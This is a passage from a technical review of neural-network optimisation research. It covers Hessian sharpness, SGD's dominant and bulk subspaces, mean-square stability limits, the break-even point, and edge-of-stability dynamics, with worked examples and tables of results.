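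The gains in accuracy are small. The researchers averaged over only two random seeds, and the paper's text and tables disagree slightly. For ResNet-32, the text gives 86.4 per cent for SGD and 87.0 for Nudged-SGD with γ = 0.01, while the table gives 86.6 and 87.3. For SimpleCNN with γ = 0.01, the text gives 87.4 per cent at a norm of 287, while the table in the appendix gives 87.1 per cent at 423. These discrepancies are about half as large as the improvement, so it is safer to conclude that the sharp solutions were no worse than to conclude that they were better.

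The base learning rate was also deliberately too low, so that any benefit of Nudged-SGD would be visible. The appendix covers other settings:

| Network, data and setting | Test accuracy, γ = 0.01 (%) | Test accuracy, γ = 0.1 (%) | Test accuracy, SGD (%) | Hessian norm, γ = 0.01 | Hessian norm, SGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10, η = 0.1 | 89.3 | 89.2 | 87.9 | 32 | 25 |
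| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10, momentum 0.9 | 89.4 | 89.3 | 89.2 | 20 | 27 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 56.9 | 57.4 | 54.1 | 1,315 | 470 |
| SimpleCNN, Fashion-MNIST | 92.6 | 92.4 | 92.5 | 294 | 159 |

Nudged-SGD gave no meaningful gain on Fashion-MNIST, with momentum, or on the film reviews. At η = 0.1 it gained 1.4 points, but its final sharpness was almost the same as SGD's, so the curvature of the final solution doesn't explain the gain. In all these settings, Nudged-SGD trained faster at first and passed through sharper regions.

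### The tiny subspace

Later in 2018, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer found in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* that the gradient lies almost entirely along the sharpest directions after a short period of training. They studied classifiers for k classes, whose Hessian typically has about k large eigenvalues. They trained with SGD but measured g, the gradient over the whole training set, and g_top, its projection onto the space of the top k eigenvectors. The fraction |g_top|²/|g|² started small and soon rose close to 1. In a small network for MNIST digits with about 90,000 weights, nearly all of the gradient lay in a 10-dimensional space.

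After about the first hundred steps, the top 10 eigenvectors spanned a similar space for the rest of the period studied, even though individual eigenvectors sometimes rotated quickly within it. The space spanned by the next 10 eigenvectors was not stable in this way. The number of large eigenvalues depended on the task. When the researchers relabelled the MNIST digits as odd or even, only two large eigenvalues remained.

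They argued that learning might happen mostly in this tiny space. To first order, a step −ηg changes the loss by −η|g|². If g_top makes up nearly all of g, stepping along g_top alone should lower the loss by nearly as much. They didn't test this prediction, and warned that training on g_top alone might change the curvature.

Gur-Ari and colleagues noticed a puzzle in their account. On a quadratic, full-batch descent multiplies the gradient by I − ηH at each step, so its components along sharp directions shrink fastest and the gradient should move out of the top space. They suggested that the remaining directions may be exactly flat, and so have no gradient, and that the quadratic approximation may fail over many steps. In their simplified model, a one-layer classifier with two tight clusters of data, all the other directions are exactly flat. In real networks most of them have small curvature,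 and moving far along them can still lower the loss a lot.

In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) trained a fully connected network on 5,000 MNIST images, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and a Transformer on 1,000 sentences from film reviews. They call the space of the top k eigenvectors the dominant subspace, and the space outside it the bulk subspace. Once the part of the gradient in the dominant subspace averaged more than 95 per cent of the gradient's length, they switched from SGD to one of two variants. Dom-SGD keeps only the part of each update in the dominant subspace, and Bulk-SGD keeps only the part in the bulk subspace. They recomputed the dominant subspace at every step of Dom-SGD.

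With Dom-SGD the loss stopped falling, and over a long run it slowly rose. Bulk-SGD reduced the loss as well as ordinary SGD did, although it discarded most of each update. Training accuracy at the switch from SGD was only about 53 per cent for the convolutional network and 69 per cent for the Transformer, so these results didn't arise because training was nearly finished. Dom-SGD also lowered sharpness, and Bulk-SGD raised it faster than SGD did. Jastrzębski and colleagues had found the same two effects in 2018 when they kept or removed a single eigenvector.

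### Why the gradient points the wrong way

Noise keeps the gradient in the top space. When Song and colleagues switched from SGD to full-batch descent, the dominant part of the gradient vanished almost at once, and when they switched back it returned. They used learning rates low enough that sharpness was still rising and was below the stability limit. This also resolves the puzzle that Gur-Ari and colleagues raised, because without noise the gradient does move out of the top space.

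Song and colleagues illustrate this with two weights and the loss L = ½(1000x² + y²). Each SGD step uses one of two training examples at random, with losses L + 100xy and L − 100xy. The learning rate is 0.0001, so ηλ is 0.1 along the sharp x axis, far below the limit of 2. The weight x settles near zero within a few dozen steps, while y takes thousands. When y has fallen to 0.5, the random part of the gradient along x is ±100y = ±50, which keeps x at a typical distance of 0.011 from zero. The table shows what an average SGD step does from x = 0.01, y = 0.5.

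| | Along x (sharp) | Along y (flat) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full gradient | 10 | 0.5 |
| Loss still to remove | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| Change in loss from following the slope | −0.010 | −0.000025 |
| Change in loss from curvature and noise | +0.013 | less than 0.00000001 |

The cosine between the gradient and the x direction is within 0.1 per cent of 1, but a step along x from the current point raises the loss on average. If the point were a little farther from the minimum along x, the step would lower the loss, and over many steps the two effects cancel. Progress along y is hundreds of times smaller per step, but it accumulates and accounts for all the lasting decrease in loss. Bulk-SGD, which moves only y, would therefore make as much lasting progress as SGD, while Dom-SGD, which moves only x, would make none.

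Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, turned this into a condition on the step size for any quadratic loss. For a set of eigenvectors, a projected step lowers the expected loss only if η is below

2 × (squared length of the full gradient) / (squared length of the mini-batch gradient, weighted by curvature)

where both lengths count only the components in that set. At the point in the table, the critical value is 2 × 100 / (1000 × 2600) ≈ 0.000077 along x and 2 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.4 along y. The learning rate of 0.0001 lies between them. Deng and colleagues prove that when the dominant eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, such an interval exists for almost any degree of alignment between the gradient and the dominant subspace. Their theory also implies that with a constant step size and a start far from the minimum, the alignment first falls and later settles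 at a high value. Some of their results assume that the dominant directions are a fixed share of all directions, whereas in a classifier they are around ten out of many thousands, so the match with real networks is only qualitative.

In full-batch descent, the gradient can also lie in the dominant subspace, but for a different reason. When Song and colleagues trained the MNIST network with η = 0.1, the gradient moved into the dominant subspace once sharpness reached the threshold of 20, because the weights were oscillating within it. Here too, removing the dominant part of the gradient did not hurt training, and keeping only that part stopped progress.

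This helps explain why momentum speeds up training. Song and colleagues calculated an effective learning rate by dividing the distance the weights moved along each part of the gradient by the length of that part. For the Transformer with full-batch descent and η = 0.01, adding momentum raised the effective rate in the bulk subspace from 0.010 to 0.083 on average, close to the tenfold increase that β = 0.9 gives for a steady gradient. In the dominant subspace the rate fell to 0.007, because successive moves there largely cancel.

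### Training without the sharpest directions

If the dominant part of the update is useless, leaving it out should allow a larger learning rate. Zakarin and Singh (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, tested this on small subsets of MNIST and CIFAR-10 with Bulk-SGD, which omits that part. Switching to Bulk-SGD with a larger η after 6,000 steps of SGD reduced the loss faster than SGD with the same η, but the loss later became unstable. When they used Bulk-SGD from the start, it matched SGD at small learning rates and often diverged at larger ones. On CIFAR-10 with η = 0.1, a fully connected network reached between 20 and 33 per cent test accuracy when 20 directions were left out, compared with 41 per cent for SGD.

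They traced the instability to curvature. Under SGD the top eigenvalues rose and levelled off, whereas under Bulk-SGD they kept rising, as did the eigenvalues outside the 20 removed directions. This follows naturally from a step-size limit. Bulk-SGD still uses the full step size η along the 21st direction, so training is stable only while that direction's eigenvalue is below about 2/η. The removed part of the update does not help reduce the loss, but without it nothing prevents the landscape from getting sharper and making the rest of the update unstable.

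Zakarin and Singh then scaled the dominant and bulk parts separately, as Nudged-SGD does. Larger bulk steps gave lower training loss, but test accuracy was highest when the dominant part had relatively more weight. Nudged-SGD had shown the opposite on ResNet-32, where smaller dominant steps gave slightly better accuracy. Some settings that favoured the bulk also did competitively on test data, and Zakarin and Singh trained on only 5,000 images, so it isn't clear which part of the update helps generalisation, if either does.

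The effect on training speed is better established. *BSFA* (2025) reports that scaling the dominant part of the update up or down barely changed how fast training converged, while scaling the bulk part changed it considerably. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) extends the result to distributed training in which several machines train separately and periodically average their weights. Training with only the bulk part of the averaged update matched the standard method and sometimes converged slightly faster.

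Training can still work in a small subspace, as long as it isn't just the few directions in which the loss curves most. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) groups directions by how strongly the trained weights depend on the initial ones, and calls "bulk" those along which a small change to the initial weights passes through training almost unchanged. Training confined to bulk directions failed unless there were about 4,000 of them, but training confined to about 300 of the directions in which training shrinks such changes worked well.

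## Stability conditions for SGD and the break-even point, 2018–2020

In the 2018 experiments on the sharpest directions, the peak of λ_max depended on the batch size, and in one run it reached only 40 per cent of the full-batch limit, 2/η. That limit can't explain either result because it doesn't include the batch size. Wu, Ma and E (2018), in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, derived a limit that includes it. They studied networks with so many weights that many minima fit the training data perfectly, and asked which of these minima SGD can stay at for a given learning rate η and batch size S.

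### A minimum that holds gradient descent but not SGD

Their toy problem has one weight x and two training examples, with minima at x = 0 and x = 1. Near 0, both examples have the loss x². Near 1, one has the loss 0.1(x − 1)² and the other 1.9(x − 1)². The average loss has curvature 2 at both minima, so full-batch gradient descent can settle at either with any η below 1.

With η = 0.7 and one example per step, an SGD step near x = 1 multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.86 on the flatter example and by 1 − 0.7 × 3.8 = −1.66 on the sharper one. One step on each makes the distance 1.43 times as large, so SGD moves away. Near x = 0, every step multiplies the distance by −0.4, and SGD converges. (The paper gives the curvatures as half these values, but the multipliers depend on the actual second derivatives.) In the simulations, SGD always left x = 1 and ended at 0, even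 when it started only 0.00001 from x = 1, while gradient descent with the same learning rate stayed at 1.

### Stability in mean square

To get a general condition, take a model with one weight x whose loss on example i is ½a_i x², so the minimum is at x = 0. Let λ be the mean of the curvatures a_i and s² their variance.

1. A step on batch B multiplies x by 1 − ηa_B, where a_B is the average curvature over the batch.
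2. Across random batches, a_B has mean λ and variance (s²/S) · (N − S)/(N − 1). The last factor is there because a batch never contains the same example twice. It equals 1 for single examples and 0 for the full batch.
3. The average of a squared quantity is its squared mean plus its variance, so

E(x_new²) = [(1 − ηλ)² + η² · (s²/S) · (N − S)/(N − 1)] · x²

4. The mean squared distance stays bounded only if the bracket is at most 1.

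When N is much larger than S, the factor (N − S)/(N − 1) is close to 1. Expanding the square and dividing by η²λ then gives

λ + s²/(Sλ) ≤ 2/η

With the full batch, the variance term vanishes and the condition reduces to λ ≤ 2/η, which is λ ≤ 200 for η = 0.01. With smaller batches, the spread of curvature between examples lowers this limit. The table shows which values of λ satisfy the condition when s = 500.

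| Batch size S | s²/S | Smallest stable λ | Largest stable λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 128 | 1,953 | 10 | 190 |
| 32 | 7,813 | 53 | 147 |
| 8 | 31,250 | none | none |

At S = 8, the left side is at least 2s/√S ≈ 354 for every λ. In general, a stable λ exists only if s ≤ √S/η, which here requires a batch size of at least 25. There is a lower limit on λ because a valley that is very flat on average pulls the weight back too weakly to offset the few examples that push it far out.

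As with the full-batch limit, keeping η/S fixed doesn't guarantee stability. Going from η = 0.01 and S = 32 to η = 0.02 and S = 64 leaves η/S unchanged, but the right side falls to 100 and the left side is never below 125, so no λ is stable.

For models with many weights, Wu and colleagues redefine s as the "non-uniformity", the square root of the largest eigenvalue of the matrix (average of H_i²) − H², where H_i is the Hessian of example i's loss. They prove a matrix version of the condition, which guarantees stability, and break it into two limits that are easier to test: λ_max ≤ 2/η and s ≤ √S/η. A larger learning rate tightens both limits, whereas a smaller batch tightens only the limit on s.

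The derivation assumes that every example's loss has its minimum at the same point. A NIPS 2018 reviewer of the paper pointed out that otherwise the gradients of single examples don't vanish at the minimum, so the weights keep fluctuating however stable it is. Mulayoff and Michaeli (2023) later showed in *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD* that if no example's loss curves downwards at the minimum, the limit on η is the same without this assumption, apart from drift along exactly flat directions. They also found the exact limit for any number of weights. With more than one weight, the inequality λ + s²/(Sλ) ≤ 2/η, with s measured along the top eigenvector, is still necessary for stability but no longer sufficient.

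### Which minima training reached

Wu and colleagues tested their limits on a fully connected network for Fashion-MNIST and a small convolutional network that told aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10. Non-uniformity takes so much computation that they used only 1,000 training examples in most runs. They chose squared error because the Hessian under cross-entropy shrinks to zero as the fit becomes perfect. With full-batch gradient descent, the final sharpness was close to the largest value the theory allows:

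| η | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limit 2/η | 200 | 40 | 20 | 4 |
| λ_max, Fashion-MNIST | 53.5 | 39.3 | 19.6 | 3.9 |
| λ_max, CIFAR-10 | 198.9 | 39.8 | 19.8 | 3.6 |

The minima had sharpness close to the limit, which was surprising because stability only requires sharpness to be below it. Wu and colleagues guessed that sharp minima are more common than flat ones. Cohen and colleagues instead attribute the result to progressive sharpening, the tendency of sharpness to rise while training is stable.

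SGD ended at minima with lower non-uniformity than gradient descent did. On CIFAR-10 with η = 0.01, non-uniformity was about 350 for gradient descent and about 100 for SGD with batches of 4, for which the limit √S/η is 200. Every solution lay inside the predicted region, with non-uniformity close to the limit for batches of 25 and well below it for batches of 4. *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020) likewise calls the bound "both valid and quite sharp" for a VGG-type network on Fashion-MNIST.

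SGD's minima were also flatter, which the two separate limits don't explain, since the limit on λ_max doesn't involve S. Wu and colleagues offer an empirical explanation. Across hundreds of solutions, including some from a 14-layer ResNet trained on 10,000 images, non-uniformity was roughly proportional to sharpness, so limiting non-uniformity also limits sharpness.

The best test of the theory started from a minimum that gradient descent had reached with η = 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST, with 200 randomly labelled images added to make the task harder. This minimum had a sharpness of 19.9, a non-uniformity of 51.7 and a test accuracy of 71.4 per cent. Training then continued from there with other settings.

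| Continued with | Limit on λ_max | Limit on s | Left the minimum? | Final test accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SGD, η = 0.1, S = 100 | 20 | 100 | no | 70.9 |
| SGD, η = 0.1, S = 4 | 20 | 20 | yes | 72.4 |
| Full batch, η = 0.3 | 6.7 | none | yes | 72.7 |
| Full batch, η = 0.5 | 4 | none | yes | 72.5 |

The two limits predict all four outcomes. The prediction for the S = 100 run is less certain than the table suggests, because putting s = 51.7 into the combined condition gives about 21, slightly above the limit of 20. But s is the largest spread over all directions, and the spread along the sharpest direction may be smaller.

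Weights that left the minimum did so within a few steps and landed in a flatter region, where the loss fell with little further change in sharpness. Wu and colleagues take the speed of the escape as evidence for instability, because escape takes exponentially long in theories where noise gradually pushes the weights over a barrier.

Small batches and large learning rates raised test accuracy by about one point here and by less than one point on the clean data. Wu and colleagues constructed an example in which the flatter solution does worse.

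### The break-even point

A condition on minima applies only at the end of training. Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues (2020), in *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks*, applied it to the whole path. They wanted a model that predicts where sharpness peaks. Write λ_C for the largest eigenvalue of the gradient covariance C. They make four assumptions:

1. Along the sharpest direction, every example's loss is a parabola, and all the parabolas have their minimum at the same point.
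2. The sharpest direction is also the direction in which gradients vary most between examples, and λ_C = αλ_max for some constant α.
3. When training is unstable along the sharpest direction, the next step lowers λ_max and takes the weights farther from the minimum along that direction.
4. Otherwise λ_max rises and the distance shrinks, unless a further rise would make training unstable.

The break-even point is the first moment at which the bracket in the mean-square condition equals 1. Under assumptions 3 and 4, λ_max and λ_C can't later exceed their values at that point. A larger η or a smaller S makes the condition harder to satisfy, so training should reach the break-even point earlier and at a lower curvature.

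To prove this, Jastrzębski and colleagues have to deal with s, which can change during training. Under assumption 1, the gradient of example i at distance d from the minimum is a_i d, so the variance of the gradients is s²d². By assumption 2 it is also αλ_max. Replacing s² with αλ_max/d² in the condition gives the curvature at the break-even point:

λ_max = 2/η − α/(S·d²)

The paper has d where the algebra gives d², but this doesn't affect the argument. Suppose two runs start from the same point, and the one with the larger η reaches its break-even point at a higher curvature. Since λ_max rises as d falls, that run also has the smaller d. Both terms of the formula would then give it a lower curvature, which is a contradiction. The same argument works for a smaller batch.

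From this model they draw two conjectures about real networks. The first is that a larger η or a smaller S lowers the highest values that λ_max and λ_C reach during training. The second is that the same changes improve the conditioning of both C and H, meaning that the ratio of the smallest non-zero eigenvalue to the largest moves closer to 1. They expect this because instability along the sharpest direction limits the largest eigenvalue but has less effect on the others. They also expect the traces of both matrices to peak at lower values.

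### Peaks of curvature and gradient variance

Most of the evidence comes from SimpleCNN, the four-layer convolutional network from the 2018 experiments. With batches of 128 on CIFAR-10, a tenfold change in η gave these results:

| η | 2/η | Peak λ_max | Peak λ_C | Best conditioning of C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 20 | 26.27 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 211.17 | 3.30 | 0.24 |

The peak of λ_max is eight times as high at the smaller learning rate, which supports the first conjecture well. However, the peaks exceed 2/η by 31 and 6 per cent, whereas under the model the break-even point is below 2/η for any batch smaller than the training set. Part of the excess may be measurement error, since the team computed the Hessian on about 5 per cent of the data and small samples overestimate λ_max on average. SGD may also briefly overshoot the limit before instability reduces the curvature.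 The experiment therefore confirms the direction and rough size of the effect, but not the equation.

The conditioning figures also need care because the team estimated C from only 25 mini-batch gradients, which gives 24 non-zero eigenvalues for a network with hundreds of thousands of weights. A ratio of 0.37 therefore describes how evenly the noise is spread over those 24 directions. They left the conditioning of the Hessian, the other half of the second conjecture, for later work.

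As predicted, smaller batches led SGD to regions where the gradient varies less between examples. The trace of C, measured with batches of 128 in both cases, peaked at 5.56 in a run with S = 10 and at 10.86 in a run with S = 100. The updates in the S = 10 run were still noisier, because variance is inversely proportional to batch size. Rescaled to the batch size each run used, the peaks are about 71 and 14, a fivefold difference rather than the tenfold one expected at the same point in weight space.

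The peaks came early, at around 60 per cent training accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 75 per cent on film reviews. The run with the lower learning rate had the higher λ_C even at equal training accuracy, so slower training doesn't explain the differences. As λ_C approached its peak, more of the steps raised the training loss. Jastrzębski and colleagues interpreted this as growing instability, but it could also come from mini-batch noise, which raises the loss on many steps even in a flat valley once the loss has levelled off.

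Two larger experiments varied only the learning rate. One fine-tuned BERT, a pre-trained language model, on MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The other trained the image classifier DenseNet-121 on ImageNet for ten epochs. In both, a larger η gave a lower peak of λ_C and better conditioning of C. The same pattern appeared in other runs with momentum and in runs where the learning rate dropped tenfold after epoch 100.

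DenseNet uses batch normalisation, which Ghorbani and colleagues had credited with improving the conditioning of the loss surface. To separate its effect from that of the learning rate, the team added it to SimpleCNN and trained with η from 0.001 to 1. Both conjectures held. At η = 0.001 the normalised network reached a λ_C of 12.05, compared with 3.30 for the plain network at η = 0.01. The team concluded that batch normalisation smooths the loss only when combined with a large learning rate. It may help mainly by making large learning rates usable, since the plain network diverged at η = 1. Very small batches were an exception, as the normalised network had worse conditioning at S = 10 than with larger batches.

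### How tight the condition is

The first two assumptions are the strongest. If all examples had the same minimum along the sharpest direction, mini-batch noise there would vanish as the weights approached it, but in real networks the noise keeps the weights moving. The formula for the break-even curvature also fails at small distances, because α/(S·d²) grows without limit and the predicted λ_max becomes negative. As for the second assumption, C and H nearly share their eigenvectors, but later measurements under cross-entropy found that gradient variance grows faster than linearly with curvature.

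In 2021 Cohen and colleagues found the condition exact for full batches, in that sharpness rises to 2/η and stays there. They credit Jastrzębski and colleagues with conjecturing this in assumptions 3 and 4, although the 2020 paper has no full-batch experiments. For SGD, Cohen and colleagues write that the condition does not appear to be "anywhere close to tight". They call the first assumption "clearly not literally true" and add that stability on average may not describe a typical run.

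A stability condition based on the mean square can class a minimum as unstable even when nearly every run converges to it. Suppose η = 0.01, each step uses one example, and half the examples have a curvature of 90 and half 250. Each step then multiplies the distance to the minimum by 0.1 or −1.5. The mean squared distance grows by 13 per cent per step, since (0.01 + 2.25)/2 = 1.13, so the minimum is unstable by this condition. But a run that draws each kind ten times in 20 steps multiplies its distance by 0.15¹⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻⁹. The average grows because of rare runs that draw almost only sharp examples.

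This problem makes the condition too strict, but the sharpness measured in SGD training suggests that it is also too loose. In the gradient descent solutions of Wu and colleagues, s was about 2.3 times λ_max. If that ratio held generally, the condition would become λ_max ≤ (2/η)/(1 + 5.3/S), a limit of 43 per cent of 2/η for batches of 4, 86 per cent for 32 and 96 per cent for 128. Mulayoff and Michaeli found a similar pattern when they trained small networks on MNIST from deliberately sharp starting points. The final sharpness was far below 2/η for very small batches and nearly equal to it for batches of 32 or more. For the condition to stop λ_max at 40 per cent of 2/η with batches of 128, s would have to be about 14 times λ_max.

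## Full-batch gradient descent at the edge of stability, 2021–2026

The limit 2/η predicts well where sharpness stops rising in full-batch training, whereas the mean-square condition predicts this poorly for mini-batch training. The 2021 experiments of Cohen and colleagues show in detail how full-batch training behaves at that limit.

### Sharpness rises to the threshold

Their main example is a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 200 units, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. The step size was 2/600, which made the threshold 600, too high for the sharpness to reach. Under squared error, sharpness dipped briefly at the start and then rose, a pattern called progressive sharpening, until the network classified 99 per cent of the images correctly.

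With η = 0.01, the threshold is 200. Once sharpness passed it, the weights oscillated along the sharpest direction by growing amounts, as they would on a quadratic. At first the oscillation was too small to affect the loss, but after about 215 steps the loss spiked. On a quadratic, training would then have diverged, but here the loss came back down and kept falling over the long term, with frequent short rises, while sharpness hovered at or just above 200. Cohen and colleagues called this regime the edge of stability.

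Sharpness stopped at 200 because of the step size, not because the landscape gets no sharper there. The researchers trained with η = 2/200 for 6,000 steps and then cut η to 2/300. Sharpness started to rise immediately and stopped only at the new threshold of 300.

The pattern appeared in fully connected and convolutional networks with several activation functions, in networks with batch normalisation, and in a Transformer trained on text. The next few Hessian eigenvalues also rose to about 2/η and levelled off. But in wide or shallow networks, or on small or easy datasets, sharpness may rise so little that ordinary step sizes stay stable throughout training.

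With momentum, sharpness levelled off at the threshold for the momentum method used. At η = 0.01 and β = 0.9, the threshold for Polyak momentum is 380. Nesterov momentum, which computes the gradient at a point slightly ahead of the current weights, has a threshold of (2 + 2β)/((1 + 2β)η), or about 136.

Under cross-entropy, sharpness often drops near the end of training. For two classes, the Hessian is approximately the average over examples of

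p(1 − p) · J Jᵀ

where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label and J is the gradient of its output with respect to the weights. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Late in training the network becomes confident about most examples and this factor collapses, although the JJᵀ part is still growing. Under squared error the factor is always 1, and the late drop does not occur. Low final sharpness under cross-entropy may therefore reflect only confident predictions.

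### The old rule for choosing the step size

Cohen and colleagues tested how much the old rule of keeping η below 2/λ_max would hinder training of a VGG image classifier with batch normalisation on all of CIFAR-10. They first followed gradient flow, the path that gradient descent takes as the step size shrinks to zero.

1. Along this path, sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6.
2. A step size that stays stable throughout must be below 2/2,227.6, or about 0.0009.
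3. Gradient flow finished training at time 14.91, where time is the number of steps multiplied by η. Stable training would therefore take at least 14.91/0.000897, or 16,622 steps.
4. With η = 0.16, training took 329 steps.

At the start of training, the larger step size, about 1/6.3, follows the old advice to set η to 1/λ_max. Its threshold is 12.5, which sharpness would exceed early in training if nothing limited it. Recomputing η = 1/λ_max at every step made the loss fall on every step, but training was much slower overall than with η fixed at its initial value.

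The inequality still correctly describes local stability, but its use changes because sharpness adapts to the step size over most of the range common in practice. For example, a measured sharpness of 200 in a run with η = 0.01 mainly reflects the choice of η.

Large steps can also reduce the loss faster on problems where sharpness doesn't rise during training. *Theoretical Insights on Training Instability in Deep Learning* (Wu, Wang and Fazel, 2025) discusses logistic regression on linearly separable data. For some such datasets, a run whose loss falls at every step can't reduce the loss below order 1/T in T steps. With a step size proportional to T, the loss oscillates at first but ends at order 1/T², up to logarithmic factors.

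### Why training does not diverge

A loss with two weights, x and w, is enough to show the mechanism:

L = ½·k·w·x² − c·w

with k and c positive. The valley runs along w, and x measures the displacement across it. The curvature across the valley is kw, so the valley gets narrower as w grows. The term −cw makes the loss fall in that direction, which gives progressive sharpening. One step of gradient descent gives

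x_new = (1 − ηkw)·x

w_new = w + η·(c − ½kx²)

When x is zero, w rises by ηc per step, but when x is large, w falls because widening the valley lowers the loss high on its walls. This effect depends on x², so it pushes w down on both walls.

Now let y = kw − 2/η, the excess of sharpness over the threshold, and write α = kc and β = k². Then

x_new = −(1 + ηy)·x

y_new = y + η·(α − ½βx²)

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022) derive these two equations in *Self-Stabilization* as an approximation for a general loss. In their derivation, α is −∇L·∇S, the rate at which ordinary descent raises the sharpness S. The restoring strength β is the squared length of ∇S. The x² term comes from the cubic part of the loss, which the quadratic analysis leaves out.

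For an example, take η = 0.01, α = 100 and β = 2,000,000. The threshold is 200, and sharpness rises by 1 per step when x is negligible. Starting from x = 0.001 at the threshold, the equations give:

| Step | Sharpness | Size of x | Extra loss, ½ × sharpness × x² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 200.0 | 0.0010 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 209.9 | 0.0015 | 0.0002 |
| 20 | 219.0 | 0.0058 | 0.004 |
| 24 | 220.5 | 0.0119 | 0.016 |
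| 31 | 194.8 | 0.0306 | 0.091 |
| 37 | 169.6 | 0.0072 | 0.004 |
| 68 | 199.5 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |

For 20 steps the oscillation grows but remains barely noticeable. Then it becomes large enough to make the loss spike and bring sharpness below 200. The oscillation dies away, sharpness rises by 1 per step again, and the cycle repeats.

The two effects balance when y = 0 and x² = 2α/β, which here gives x = 0.01. The run circles this point without settling on it. Faster sharpening (a larger α) makes both the oscillation and the swings in sharpness bigger.

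Training continues almost as usual in the remaining directions. Damian and colleagues show that the path stays close to that of projected gradient descent, which takes an ordinary step and then removes any movement that would push sharpness above 2/η. In effect, training minimises the loss while keeping sharpness at or below 2/η. This explains the step-size experiment, since cutting η from 2/200 to 2/300 raises the sharpness limit from 200 to 300.

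The analysis assumes that only one eigenvalue has reached the threshold, although several usually do. It also takes progressive sharpening as given.

### Averaging out the oscillation

With several oscillating directions, the step-by-step dynamics can be chaotic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, therefore modelled only the average path. If the weights oscillate around a centre along the sharpest direction, the average gradient equals the gradient at the centre plus ½σ²∇S, where σ² is the variance of the oscillation. The centre then follows

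dw/dt = −η·[∇L + ½σ²∇S]

Sharpness stays at 2/η only when σ² = 2α/β, the value at which the two equations above balance. When several eigenvalues are at the threshold, a covariance matrix replaces σ². Three conditions determine this matrix: no eigenvalue may rise above 2/η, the oscillation must lie within the directions that have reached 2/η, and the matrix must be positive semidefinite.

They derived the central flow informally and tested it on real networks. In one run, they trained a Vision Transformer on part of CIFAR-10 with η = 0.01, and the top eigenvalue reached 200 at about step 2,900 and the next one at about step 3,600. The central flow stayed close to the actual weights, while gradient flow ended up far from them. The central flow also predicted the variance of each oscillation, though individual swings looked erratic.

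The central flow explains why the loss curve is uneven. The average loss during training is the loss at the centre plus σ²/η for each oscillating direction, which is 0.01 at the balance point of the example above. The loss at the centre never rises, so any rise in the average comes from the oscillations. "A Walk with SGD" described iterates bouncing at some height above a valley floor, and for full-batch descent the central flow gives formulas for both the floor and the height.

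It also shows that, with one eigenvalue at the threshold, the loss at the centre of the oscillation falls at the rate η(|∇L|² − α²/β) per step, which is slower than gradient flow's η|∇L|². The VGG run fits this. At η = 0.16 it needed 329 steps, or 329 × 0.16 ≈ 53 units of time, against 14.91 for gradient flow. A larger η takes fewer steps per unit of time but confines training to a smaller region.

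The approximation gets worse as η grows. Large loss spikes and higher-order terms of the loss also make it less accurate, more often under cross-entropy than under squared error.

### Oscillations that neither grow nor die

Weights can also keep bouncing without moving to a flatter region. For example, the loss log(cosh x) for a single weight x looks like ½x² near zero and like a straight line far away. Its curvature at the minimum is 1, so the limit on η is 2. With η = 2.2, the weight moves away from the minimum, but the curvature decreases as it does, and the weight ends up jumping between about 0.55 and −0.55 forever.

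Mathematicians call this change a flip bifurcation: a fixed point becomes unstable and a stable cycle of two points takes its place. For a single weight, it happens when 3(f‴)² − f″f⁗ is positive at the minimum, where f″, f‴ and f⁗ are the second, third and fourth derivatives of the loss. For log(cosh x), the expression equals 2.

Gan (2026), in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, extends this to networks whose minima form a continuous surface. The weights settle into a two-point cycle across the surface if a generalised version of that expression is positive. They also drift along the surface towards lower sharpness, so the cycle shrinks and training converges. Gan proves convergence from nearby starting points when η is exactly 2/λ_max at some minimum, a case the classical theory excludes. Experiments suggest that the expression is positive at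 the minima of real networks, but Gan notes that no theory explains why.

A different argument from the same year starts from the loss. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, shows that a gradient descent step d changes the loss by exactly

−½|d|²·(2/η − r)

where r is a weighted average of the curvature along the step. Adding up all the steps gives

average of r, weighted by |d|² = 2/η − 2 × (total fall in loss) / (sum of |d|²)

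The loss has a lower bound, so if the weight updates stay large, the sum in the denominator grows without limit and the average curvature must approach 2/η. Litman observed this in runs at four learning rates.

Litman presents this as the reason curvature is forced to 2/η from any starting point, but the conclusion depends on the steps staying long. In a run with very small steps, the sum of |d|² is about η times the fall in loss, so the right-hand side is close to zero and nothing pushes curvature upwards. The identity shows that if the loss has levelled off while the weights still move, the average curvature along the steps must be 2/η, but it doesn't explain how training reaches that state.

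### Adaptive and non-Euclidean optimisers

RMSProp and Adam divide each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. Put these divisors on the diagonal of a matrix P. The stability condition for a step without momentum then becomes

λ_max(P^(−1/2) · H · P^(−1/2)) < 2/η

so a curvature of 1,000 along a weight with a divisor of 10 counts as 100. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, by Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues, found that adaptive optimisers usually train at the edge in this sense. According to *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026), the result holds mainly for full or very large batches, and with P frozen at its current value.

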